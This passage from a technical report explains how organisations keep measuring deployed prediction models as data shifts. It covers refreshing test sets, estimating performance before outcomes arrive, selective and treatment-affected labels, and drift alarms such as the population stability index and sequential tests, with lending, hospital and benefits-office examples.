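With a fixed window, the lender keeps quoting the previous half-year's 70% until the new half-year ends, but each result comes from different loans, so the results are easy to compare. A rolling window drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one, so its result starts to change straight away, though the first change is only about 3 points, well within the margin. Consecutive results also share five of their six months, so three poor results in a row may be one bad month counted three times.

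Time weighting keeps older loans but gives them less influence. In the example, the 12 months contain 600 defaults, and the effective number is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which comes to about 384. More than half the total weight falls on the latest three months, but a fifth still falls on loans from the older half of the year. That is why the reading hasn't reached 50% after six months. Fernández-Narro and colleagues suggest sliding windows or time weighting for training models when conditions change gradually. For testing, weighting makes the result harder to explain to a committee, and at these volumes the gain in precision is small. A rolling six-month window, with the latest month shown separately, would probably serve this lender as well.

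### A frozen set and a rolling set

A team can keep two test sets. It leaves one unchanged to compare versions of the system, and keeps updating the other with recent data to measure current performance.

The frozen set makes comparisons more precise because both versions are tested on the same cases. Suppose that, out of 300 defaults, a new version catches 20 that the old version missed and misses 8 that the old version caught. The net gain is 12 defaults, or 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, since only the 28 cases on which the versions disagree contribute to the uncertainty. If the lender had tested each version on a different set of 300 defaults, the margin would have been about 7 points, too large to distinguish the improvement from chance.

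An unchanged system that gives the same output for the same input will always get the same score on a frozen test set. A team that reports only that score may therefore keep reporting 70% sensitivity while sensitivity on current data falls to 50%.

A frozen set also becomes less reliable with frequent use. If 20 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best scorer on 300 defaults would look about 5 points better than it is, purely by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but a team that keeps picking the top scorer on the same cases should expect some. The team can keep an additional set that developers never see and use it only for approvals.

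A rolling set has different weaknesses. If the team compares each result only with the previous one, a decline of half a point a month never looks alarming, though it adds up to 6 points in a year. The team should also compare each result with the one on which it approved the system. If a new version and new conditions arrive in the same month, a rolling score cannot separate their effects. The team can separate them by keeping the old version running in the background and scoring both versions on the recent cases.

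### When the score moves but the world has not

A refreshed test can give a different score even when the new cases come from the same period as the old ones. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each object.

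Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The model that scored highest on the original set dropped from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, the margin of error was at most about 1 point, so chance can't explain the fall. Ageing is also an unlikely explanation, because the images came from a similar period to the original ones.

Another possible cause was overfitting to the old test set, which developers had used for almost a decade. If that were the main cause, later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, should have improved less on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new set, and the order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might still have contributed a similar amount to every model's drop in accuracy. A lender that tests every version on the same 300 defaults also shouldn't take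 reassurance from their result, since ImageNet's test set is far larger.

They suspected instead that the cause was how the images had been selected. At least ten workers had judged each candidate image, and the share who picked it for a given object is a rough measure of how easy the image is to recognise. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool, using a different selection rule for each, and checked the labels by hand.

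| Selection rule | Average share of workers who picked the image | Change in average accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images picked by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the most frequently picked images | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same objects, but changing only the rule for selecting them changed accuracy by about 14 points, more than the spread between most of the models in the study.

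Even after matching, the new test set may have been harder than the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the workers' choices again and found a statistical bias in the matching. Ten judgements give only a rough estimate of how easy an image is, so if the candidate pool contains more hard images than the original set, some of them will look easier than they are and be included. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the apparent drop therefore seems to have come from how the new test was built.

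The lender can make the same kind of mistake if its new debt collector records a default after 60 days without payment and the old one waited 90. It can measure the effect by applying the 60-day rule to some of last year's loans. If the system scores 70% on those loans under the 90-day rule and 64% under the 60-day rule, the change of rule accounts for the 6-point difference.

Sometimes the cases in a test set become easier or harder. In the Valencia study, Fernández-Narro and colleagues trained models to predict from the dispatcher's notes whether a caller's life was in danger. The models scored highest on calls from 2020, whichever years they had trained on. The researchers attribute this to lockdown, which made the task simpler by reducing the variety of injuries and routine emergencies. A manager who tested a new version on the 2020 calls might have credited it with the higher score.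 Testing the old version on the same calls would have exposed the error, because its score would have risen too.

### When to refresh

The simplest approach is to update the test set on a schedule. The lender adds each month's loans once their outcomes are known, and nobody has to decide whether an update is necessary. But sudden changes can happen between scheduled updates, so the team also needs to update the test set in response to events it knows about, such as a new application form, a changed loan policy or a new medical record system.

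Measured shift can catch changes that nobody announced. The dashi library compares the distributions of data from two periods, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. With M as the average of P and Q, the distance is

√(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

where D(P‖M) is the average, over cases from P, of the base-2 logarithm of P/M. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose every loan used to come through a branch, and now 20% come through a car dealer's website. M is then 90% branch and 10% website, and the distance is about 0.33. The number tells the lender that its applications have changed, but not whether its scores have got worse. To study that, dashi can also train a model on each period and test it on all the others.

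In the Valencia records, this approach revealed an abrupt change at the end of 2014, when the emergency service changed its protocols and its information storage system. Models trained only on the earliest calls did worst on later ones. Further shifts followed in March 2020 and July 2021. The researchers haven't established the cause of the March 2020 shift, so an organisation that refreshed its tests only after known events could have missed it.

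Fernández-Narro and colleagues advise treating an abrupt shift as a boundary between dataset versions. In the lender's rolling window, the pooled figure three months after the drop from 70% to 50% is 60%, which describes neither the old conditions nor the new. With a boundary, the lender closes the old version, starts another, and reports the two separately. The new version's estimate is imprecise at first, because the first month has only about 50 defaults and the lender must wait just over a year, including the label delay, for the 323 it needs. Until then, the lender should make clear which figure is the rough estimate for current conditions and which is the more precise one for the earlier period.

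They also suggest that a team may discard data from a short, isolated shock as outliers. That makes sense for a test meant to describe ordinary months, but the lender should archive those loans, because they are its only evidence of how the system behaves in a crisis.

### Why the deployer needs its own cases

Even a current test set from the provider is a poor substitute for the deployer's own. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed unevenly across hospitals. In the Mexican COVID-19 data, models transferred well between some types of health institution and poorly between others. Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend checking each source separately. The Federal Reserve also considers it important that someone inside or outside the bank validates a vendor's product.

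The deployer should withhold at least part of its test set from the provider. If the provider tunes the system on a test case, the deployer can no longer use that case as an independent check.

Small deployers may not have enough cases. A credit union that makes 50 loans a month, with the same 5% default rate, sees two or three defaults a month and would need almost 11 years of loans to measure sensitivity to within 5 points. It could pool cases with similar lenders if it checks that their borrowers resemble its own. It can measure specificity on its own loans, because if specificity is 90%, a 5-point margin takes about 139 repaid loans, or three months of lending. It can then at least tell whether the system sends far more good borrowers to review than it expected from the provider's test report.

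## How can performance be measured before the true outcomes are known?

Even a test set that a lender updates every month describes loans it made at least six months ago. To judge this month's scores now, the lender has to estimate the outcomes. Waiting for the true outcomes leaves two other problems unsolved. If the lender refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. A system can also change the outcome it predicts. If a nurse treats a patient because of an alert and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

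### How long the wait is

In the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, outcomes on acute wards were usually known within hours or days, while those for diagnoses and scans took weeks. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and that a subscription service can't be sure a customer has left until some time has passed. Solozobov (2026) writes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that financial firms also take time to check and approve software changes, and that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

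The outcomes that arrive first are a biased sample. Two months after making a batch of loans, the lender knows only about the fastest defaults and the earliest full repayments. Leest and colleagues faced this problem with a dataset that contained only settled loans, so they left out the most recent loans to limit the bias.

There are several ways to estimate performance during the wait. Each depends on something staying the same.

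| Method | What has to hold | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight old cases by their inputs | The risk for a given input is unchanged | Label shift, concept drift |
| Reweight old cases by their outcomes | Cases with a given outcome look the same as before | Covariate shift, concept drift |
| Use the model's own confidence | Its probabilities are still calibrated | Label shift, concept drift, or covariate shift towards cases on which it is badly calibrated |
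| Use a proxy outcome | The proxy still goes with the real outcome | Any change in the link between the two |
| Check a small random sample | Someone can establish the right answer now | None of the three shifts, but the estimate is imprecise |

### Reweighting old cases

Suppose 20% of last year's borrowers were self-employed and 40% of this month's are. The lender can count each self-employed borrower in last year's data twice and each of the others as three-quarters of a borrower. The old loans then have the same mix as the new ones, and the system's score on them is an estimate of its current performance. In general, the weight for a case with inputs x is

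w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

This works under covariate shift, as long as the old data include every kind of case found in the new data. Under label shift, the lender would instead weight by outcome, using P_new(y) / P_old(y). Some techniques can estimate the new outcome rate from the inputs alone.

You can't tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift has occurred. In the missed phone bill example, 5% of borrowers default, and 40% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers have missed a bill, so 11.5% of all borrowers have missed one. This month the share is 13%, which either kind of shift could produce. If it is covariate shift, the risk of default for someone who missed a bill is still 17%, and the overall default rate has risen only from 5% to 5.2%. If it is label shift, the overall default rate has doubled to 10%, and the risk for someone who missed a bill is 31%.

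Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's current accuracy without assumptions that determine the new relation between inputs and outcome. A method that gives the right answer under covariate shift can therefore give a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. Dolin and colleagues add that the covariate-shift assumption is typically impossible to verify in practice without explicit testing.

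*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents a method for estimating performance when the outcome rate and a few of the inputs change at the same time. This is more realistic than assuming that only one of the two changes, but the lender still has to assume that only a few inputs have changed.

### Using the model's own confidence

If the lender's scores are well calibrated, it can estimate performance on the day it makes the loans. Suppose the 100 loans it sends to review have an average predicted risk of 30%, and the other 900 have an average of about 2.2%. The lender should expect 30 defaults in the first group and 20 in the second, so its estimated sensitivity is 60% and its estimated precision is 30%.

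Now suppose a recession doubles every borrower's risk but applications look the same as before. The system will miss 40 defaults, but the estimate will still be 20, because it comes from the scores, which haven't changed. Solozobov warns that such estimates typically overstate performance after concept drift, when an organisation most needs them to be right. Relying on calibration is also risky, since it had deteriorated badly in Kopanitsa's ward and sepsis systems.

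Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from a classifier's confidence without assuming that its probabilities are correct. If the classifier was right on 90% of old cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded, say 0.7. If only 84% of new cases exceed 0.7, they estimate current accuracy at 84%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But they acknowledge that the method must fail on some kinds of shift in the data, as their proof implies. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a lender, since a system that never sent anyone to review would be correct about 95% of the time.

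### Proxy outcomes

A lender that can't wait for defaults could use missed first payments as a proxy. Dolin and colleagues list similar proxies in medicine, such as billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. They caution that these can be noisy and can become less reliable over time. If the lender starts offering a three-month payment holiday, for example, missed first payments will almost disappear while just as many borrowers default later. The lender should keep comparing the proxy with actual defaults as they come in.

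Solozobov proposes watching several indirect signs, including changes in the inputs, changes in the scores and the model's uncertainty. He tested a combination of three kinds of sign on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, adding artificial drift and simulating waits of 30 to 180 days for the true outcomes. The combination detected the drift every time the inputs had changed, but not when only the relation between inputs and fraud had changed.

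This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the drift was artificial, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to a real bank. The failure is more convincing, because a method that uses only inputs and scores can't detect a change that affects neither. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause such a change by making their transactions look like everyone else's.

### Checking a small sample

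Sometimes the true outcomes can be established now, but checking every case would take too much work. For example, a benefits office might use software to sort claims into routine and suspicious. An auditor needs hours to check whether the software sorted a claim correctly. A second program estimates the chance of error for each claim, but nobody knows how good those estimates are.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many doubtful estimates with a few trusted answers. Let Y be 1 if the software got a claim wrong and 0 if it got it right, and let f(X) be the estimated chance of error. The office wants the average of Y, written E[Y]. Whatever the quality of f, it is true that

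E[Y] = E[f(X)] − E[f(X) − Y]

because the two f terms cancel. The office can calculate the first term on all the unchecked claims. It needs true answers only for the second term, the average mistake in the estimates, and it can measure that on a small random sample.

Suppose the estimated errors average 8% on the unchecked claims. On 200 claims that the auditor checks, the estimates average 9%, but the software was actually wrong on 12%. The estimates are therefore 3 points too low, and the corrected error rate is

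8% − (9% − 12%) = 11%

According to the estimates, the 200 checked claims were slightly harder than the rest. The correction accounts for this difference, which the office would have ignored by reporting only the auditor's 12%.

It can also make the result more precise. With n checked and N unchecked claims, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance. The auditor's figure alone has a margin of about 4.5 points. If the differences between estimate and truth have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the office has 10,000 unchecked claims, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. To get the same precision from audits alone, the auditor would have to check about 330 claims instead of 200. If the estimates are poor, however, the combined margin can be wider than the auditor's own.

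Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use an adjustable version that lets the office choose how much weight to give the estimates. At half weight, the corrected rate is 12% + ½ × (8% − 9%) = 11.5%, and at zero weight it is the auditor's 12%. They apply the method repeatedly over time and base an alarm on the results. Unlike methods that use no new labels, theirs needs no assumption about the quality of the estimates, but it does need a few true answers in every round.

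Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that their formula for an average is the difference estimator from survey sampling, which is older than machine learning. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared their method with an earlier correction and found that the Angelopoulos method's confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. The earlier correction achieved this only under very strong assumptions, such as a prediction model that was exactly right.

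In its basic form, the method requires the checked and unchecked claims to come from the same population. If the auditor checks only suspicious claims, the 3-point correction may be wrong for routine ones. The office also has to keep the 200 claims out of the data used to train the program that estimates errors. Dolin and colleagues discuss choosing the cases on which a model is most uncertain, which should reveal more errors per hour of work. A plain average over those cases would overstate the error rate, so the office needs either a random sample or a calculation that corrects for how it chose the cases.

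A checked sample doesn't help the lender in the same way, because no auditor can tell today whether a loan will default next spring. The lender could use 200 loans from last year, but it would have to assume that last year's mistakes resemble this year's. For benefit claims or X-rays, which an expert can often judge now, a regular random sample is the best of these methods because it can also reveal concept drift.

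### Replaying changes on old cases

A change in the data may also come from a fault in the software that supplies it, as when the car dealer's website sent annual income in a field meant for monthly income. Leest and colleagues show that such faults can make the usual performance estimates badly wrong. Their main example is a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening falls because users are losing interest, more of them will cancel. But it may also fall because the software failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gap with zeros, even though the users haven't changed.

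The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new case with an old one and assigns it the old case's outcome. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
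| Listening records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for one cause but did worse than no method for the other. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either method.

Leest and colleagues therefore treat changes in the population and faults in the data as separate mechanisms and reproduce both on old cases with known outcomes. Suppose a fault has wiped the employment field from 60% of the lender's new applications. The team takes last year's loans, blanks the same field in 60% of them and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights those loans to match the new applicants, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, such as region. It runs the model on the altered loans and scores the model's outputs against the known outcomes. If the team repeats the test without the fault,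 the difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much repairing the fault would improve the model's performance.

The researchers tested this on twelve public datasets and on data about streaming subscriptions, trip durations and loans. The differences between populations in these data were real, but the researchers added the faults themselves: missing fields, failed matches between tables, out-of-date summaries, delayed events, changed category codes or units, and partly completed software updates.

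The combined method, which reproduces both mechanisms, generally gave the most accurate estimates. For loan defaults with missing inputs, the average error in the estimated AUROC was 2.8 points when the researchers assumed no change, 2.1 with reweighting and about 1.2 with the combined method. For F1 on the same loans, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error than the combined method, 2.9 points against 3.4. On the streaming data with missing inputs, the combined method reduced the error in F1 from 11.2 points to 6.8, which is still large.

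In a twelve-week simulation on the streaming data, where outcomes arrived after 37 days, the method was more useful for choosing repairs. A team that repaired whatever had changed most would have started with the wrong fault. In week 6, a failed match affected many users, but fixing it would have gained little, and a changed payment code mattered more. By week 12, updating an increasingly stale summary of users' listening would have lowered the F1 score.

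The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall occurred even without the added faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Concept drift may explain it, because reweighting can't reproduce a change in how users with the same recorded inputs behave. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the team had identified every fault correctly. The estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified, and nobody has yet tested the method on real incidents in a working system.

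### Outcomes that nobody will ever see

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Suppose the lender makes its 1,000 loans a month and refuses another 200 applicants. If 25% of those refused would have defaulted, the refusals prevented 50 defaults and turned away 150 good borrowers. If only 5% would have defaulted, the refusals prevented 10 defaults and turned away 190 good borrowers. The lender's repayment records are the same in both cases.

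Doctors have long known a related problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions from heart tracings. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a system flags 60 of them. If doctors order the definitive test for all 60 but for only 10 of the 40 it missed, the hospital will know of only 70 cases. The system will then appear to have caught 86% of cases, when it caught 60%.

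Lenders sometimes predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that average error can't be determined under selective labels without some further assumption. The usual assumption in reject inference is that a refused applicant carries the same risk as an accepted one with the same recorded details. This is doubtful when a loan officer refused someone for an unrecorded reason, such as an evasive answer at interview.

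Reweighting is difficult if the lender refuses everyone with two recent missed payments, because its data then contain no such borrowers to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels, even when the records contain everything relevant. They suggest using consistent expert decisions as a partial source of labels. The lender could label applicants as likely defaulters if every loan officer would refuse them. The risk is that the officers agree because they share a prejudice.

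*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It uses ordinary measures for cases whose outcome is certain and evaluates the others separately against experts' judgements of what would have happened. A hospital that reports the two results side by side makes clear which one rests on opinion. The paper also mentions an approach that uses differences between decision-makers. If a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, the lenient officers' loans show how some of the strict officers' refusals would have turned out. This approach provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses.

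### Outcomes that the system changed

Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate in a month without help. A system raises alerts for 200 patients, including 60 of these, so its sensitivity is 60% and its precision 30%. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 60 deteriorations. The records now show 70 deteriorations, only 30 of them after an alert, so sensitivity appears to be 43% and precision 15%. The system looks much less accurate because the records don't include the 30 deteriorations it helped prevent.

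Acting on a score can also make it look more accurate. If a lender charges higher interest to people with poor scores, the higher payments will cause some of them to default. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses similar cases in medicine and finds that a model can harm patients while still ranking them well, and that a fall in its ranking performance may be a sign that using it helps them. A manager who judges systems only by AUROC, which measures ranking, could therefore keep a harmful system and switch off a helpful one.

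Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem the name performative prediction in 2020. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the expected error on D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on new data would give the same model back, but that doesn't make the model good. A lender's pricing model could be stable because it causes the defaults it predicts, and a different model might lead to fewer defaults and smaller errors.

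*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if an organisation retrains its model only on the people it accepted, the model can end up arbitrarily far from the stable one. In the paper's simplest example, the organisation accepts only people who turn out well, so its data never contain a failure.

Retraining can also make hospital models less accurate. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated the use of predictive models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often doctors followed the predictions and how well treatment worked. They then used the altered records to retrain a model that predicts death. With its sensitivity held at 90%, its specificity fell by between 9% and 39% after one retraining. A likely reason is that the records now included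 patients with dangerous readings who had survived because of treatment, making such readings look less dangerous than they are.

Using one model can also spoil the data for another. In the researchers' simulations, a model for predicting death had 8% to 15% lower specificity if it was created when a kidney-injury model was already in use. When both models ran at once, acting on one model's predictions reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%. The size of these effects depends on how many doctors follow the advice and how well it works, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

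The same problem affects a real system in Scotland, a score called SPARRA that predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, GPs could already see and act on the third version's scores while researchers were preparing the fourth. The fourth version's training data may therefore include patients who stayed out of hospital because their GPs acted on high scores from the third.

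Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating models that worked in every simulated setting, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when a model has been used. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends tracking every patient affected by a prediction. The log should record who saw the alert and what they did about it. Analysts could then separate treated from untreated patients, but they still couldn't tell what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Hospitals also can't simply leave treated patients out of the retraining data, because they are mostly the high-risk patients the model most needs to recognise.

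### The price of random exceptions

Holding back some alerts at random is the most direct way to find out what would have happened without them. If the ward withholds 5% of its 200 monthly alerts, after a year it will have 120 patients whose outcomes the alerts did not affect, and it can estimate precision at 30% with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. About 36 of those patients will have deteriorated, and staff could have prevented this in 18 of them.

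Withholding alerts to get such a rough figure would be very hard to justify if the hospital already had good evidence that they help. It is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, because patients without an alert then lose no known benefit and some avoid unnecessary antibiotics. The evidence will also become outdated. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a randomised trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date, and that a change in the definition of sepsis in 2016 would have disrupted any trial running at the time.

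A hospital can get some of this information before launch by running the system silently, with nobody seeing the alerts. This doesn't take away alerts that the ward has come to depend on, but once staff know the system works well, they should not leave it silent for long. After launch, the hospital can compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. This comparison doesn't require withholding alerts, but it measures their effect only for patients near the threshold.

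Random exceptions are easier to defend when mistakes do less harm. The benefits office can check some routine claims at random, though this takes the auditor's time and worries some claimants who have done nothing wrong. The lender can approve 10 of its 200 refused applicants at random each month. If a quarter of them default, after a year it will have about 30 extra defaults and will know the default rate among refused applicants to within 8 percentage points. Defaulting also leaves borrowers with debt and a damaged credit record, so the lender should keep these loans small and leave out anyone who clearly can't afford the payments, although it then won't learn how often the people it leaves out would have defaulted.

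## When does a change in the data justify an alarm?

A lender that tracks its applications, scores and results will see all of them change every month, because the borrowers are different each month. Most of these changes are harmless, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms if every change set one off. But without any alarms, the lender would learn of a failure from its losses.

### Inputs, outputs and measured performance

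An input alarm compares this month's applications with earlier ones. It could have caught the faulty income data from the car dealer's website within days. An output alarm compares the model's scores instead, so it doesn't go off when only an input that the model barely uses has changed. Both work on the day the lender makes its loans. A performance alarm compares predictions with true outcomes. It is the only direct measure of failure, but this lender has to wait six months for the outcomes.

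Any of these alarms can go off without the others. An advertising campaign may bring in younger borrowers whom the model scores just as accurately as older ones, so the performance alarm doesn't go off. In a recession that leaves the applications unchanged, only the performance alarm will go off. The lender should record the alarms separately, because an analyst who sees a single warning for "drift" can't tell whether to check a data feed or the model.

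### The population stability index

In credit scoring, the most widely used measure of such changes is the population stability index, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The lender sorts its loans into bands and compares each band's share at approval, p, with its share now, q:

PSI = sum over the bands of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Suppose the scores have moved like this:

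| Score band | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. This lender's index is below 0.10, even though the highest-risk band has grown from 200 loans a month to 300. If analysts review every loan in that band, they now have 50% more loans to review.

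The customary lines also ignore the number of loans. The review describes work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a rescaled version of the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. With three bands and samples of n and m loans, chance alone would push the index above

(1/n + 1/m) × 5.99

about one time in 20. For two samples of 1,000 loans, that is 0.012, so an index of 0.063 is very unlikely to be chance. For two samples of 100 it is 0.12, so the same 0.063 is unremarkable and even 0.10 could easily be noise.

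### Two-sample tests

Comparing the index with a chance level is a two-sample test. Such a test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, 50% of loans used to fall in the low-risk band and 40% do now, so the gap is at least 10 points. A gap of about 6 points is significant at the 5% level with 1,000 loans in each sample, but with 200 in each, the gap must be almost 14 points.

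Dolin and colleagues describe a way to turn any measure of distance into a test. The analyst pools the loans from the two periods, shuffles the labels that show which period each came from, and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012. The same procedure works for images, with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy that can compare many features at once.

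A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. If a national lender compares two samples of 100,000 loans, a shift of half a percentage point from the low-risk band to the high-risk band is significant at the 5% level, but no manager would act on it.

### Many tests and many looks

The usual 5% error rate applies to one test done once. Suppose the lender tests 20 independent inputs every month and nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is

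1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the lender can expect about 12 false alarms a year. Real inputs, such as income and loan size, tend to move together, which changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the problem. The lender could test each input at 0.25% instead, which brings the combined chance down to about 5%, but it would then miss more of the real changes. For organisations with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the proportion of alarms that are false.

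Checking one growing sample repeatedly causes a similar problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this on simulated data with a known true average, using an ordinary confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10%. When they calculated the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, its error rate stayed within 10%. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the allowed error rate among the checks is valid, but it makes the bound looser than necessary because successive checks share most of their data.

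### Tests that allow constant looking

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose sequential tests, whose error rate covers the whole period of use. One version works like a bet. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example will tolerate an error rate of up to 15% in its claim-sorting software. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets, claim by claim, that the true rate is higher. Whenever the auditor finds an error, the gambler's money grows by 42.5%. Whenever the software was right, it shrinks by 7.5%. If the true rate is exactly 15%, the game is fair:

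0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The office can therefore look at the gambler's total after every checked claim and sound the alarm when it reaches £20. The chance of a false alarm over the software's whole life is at most 5%.

The betting method also raises an alarm sooner when the failure is worse. It needs about 350 checked claims on average if the true error rate is 20%, and about 60 if it is 30%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the general pattern for a related method, where the expected delay is shorter the more the change has increased the model's error.

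The full procedure also allows for doubt about how good the system was to begin with. From the approval test, the office calculates an upper bound U on the original error rate. From the checked claims, it keeps updating a lower bound L on the error rate in use. The alarm sounds when

L > U + ε

where ε is the increase it has decided to tolerate. Smaller changes, and changes that leave the error rate alone, don't count as failures. The method makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it also covers concept drift, but it does need true answers, even if they arrive late.

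Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring and scribbled zigzags did not consistently cause harm. Moving the digit within the frame did, though it is arguably the mildest of these distortions to a human eye. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest of three levels consistently caused harm. An alarm that monitored the images themselves could have sounded for all of these changes.

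The basic version tracks the average error since the start, so after long use it is slow to detect a change. If the software gets 10% of its first 2,000 claims wrong and 20% from then on, the average takes another 2,000 claims to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test detects a change. This changes the guarantee, since some test will eventually give a false alarm. With monthly steps and a 1% chance of a false alarm for each test, false alarms come at least 100 months apart on average.

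### Fewer checked cases

The auditor has limited time to check cases, which limits how quickly such a test can work. Zhang and colleagues reduce the delay by adding prediction-powered inference, which uses a few true answers to correct estimates on many unchecked cases. In their experiments, each step supplied one checked case and 15 unchecked ones.

| Task | Step at which the true error passed the limit | Alarm with both kinds of case | Alarm with checked cases only |
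|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| A language model answering harder questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

The unchecked cases shortened the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. On the noisy images, a monitor that used no true answers never raised an alarm. The quality of the estimates made a larger difference. The researchers compared five models as the source of estimates for the second task, and the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

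In a separate run without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target, as the theory predicts. But the researchers allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% in most experiments, and a hospital that wanted 5% would wait longer for an alarm. The shifts were also artificial. The method is a modest improvement for an organisation that already checks cases regularly.

### Does a shift in the inputs predict worse performance?

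Input alarms work without true answers, so they would be useful if they reliably predicted failure. The best evidence that they can is in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used MIMIC-IV records of 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The patient died in 2.9% of these admissions. They trained models for each year to predict death in hospital and tested every model on every year. Without using the models' results, they also measured how much the data differed between years and used a clustering algorithm to divide the years into two groups.

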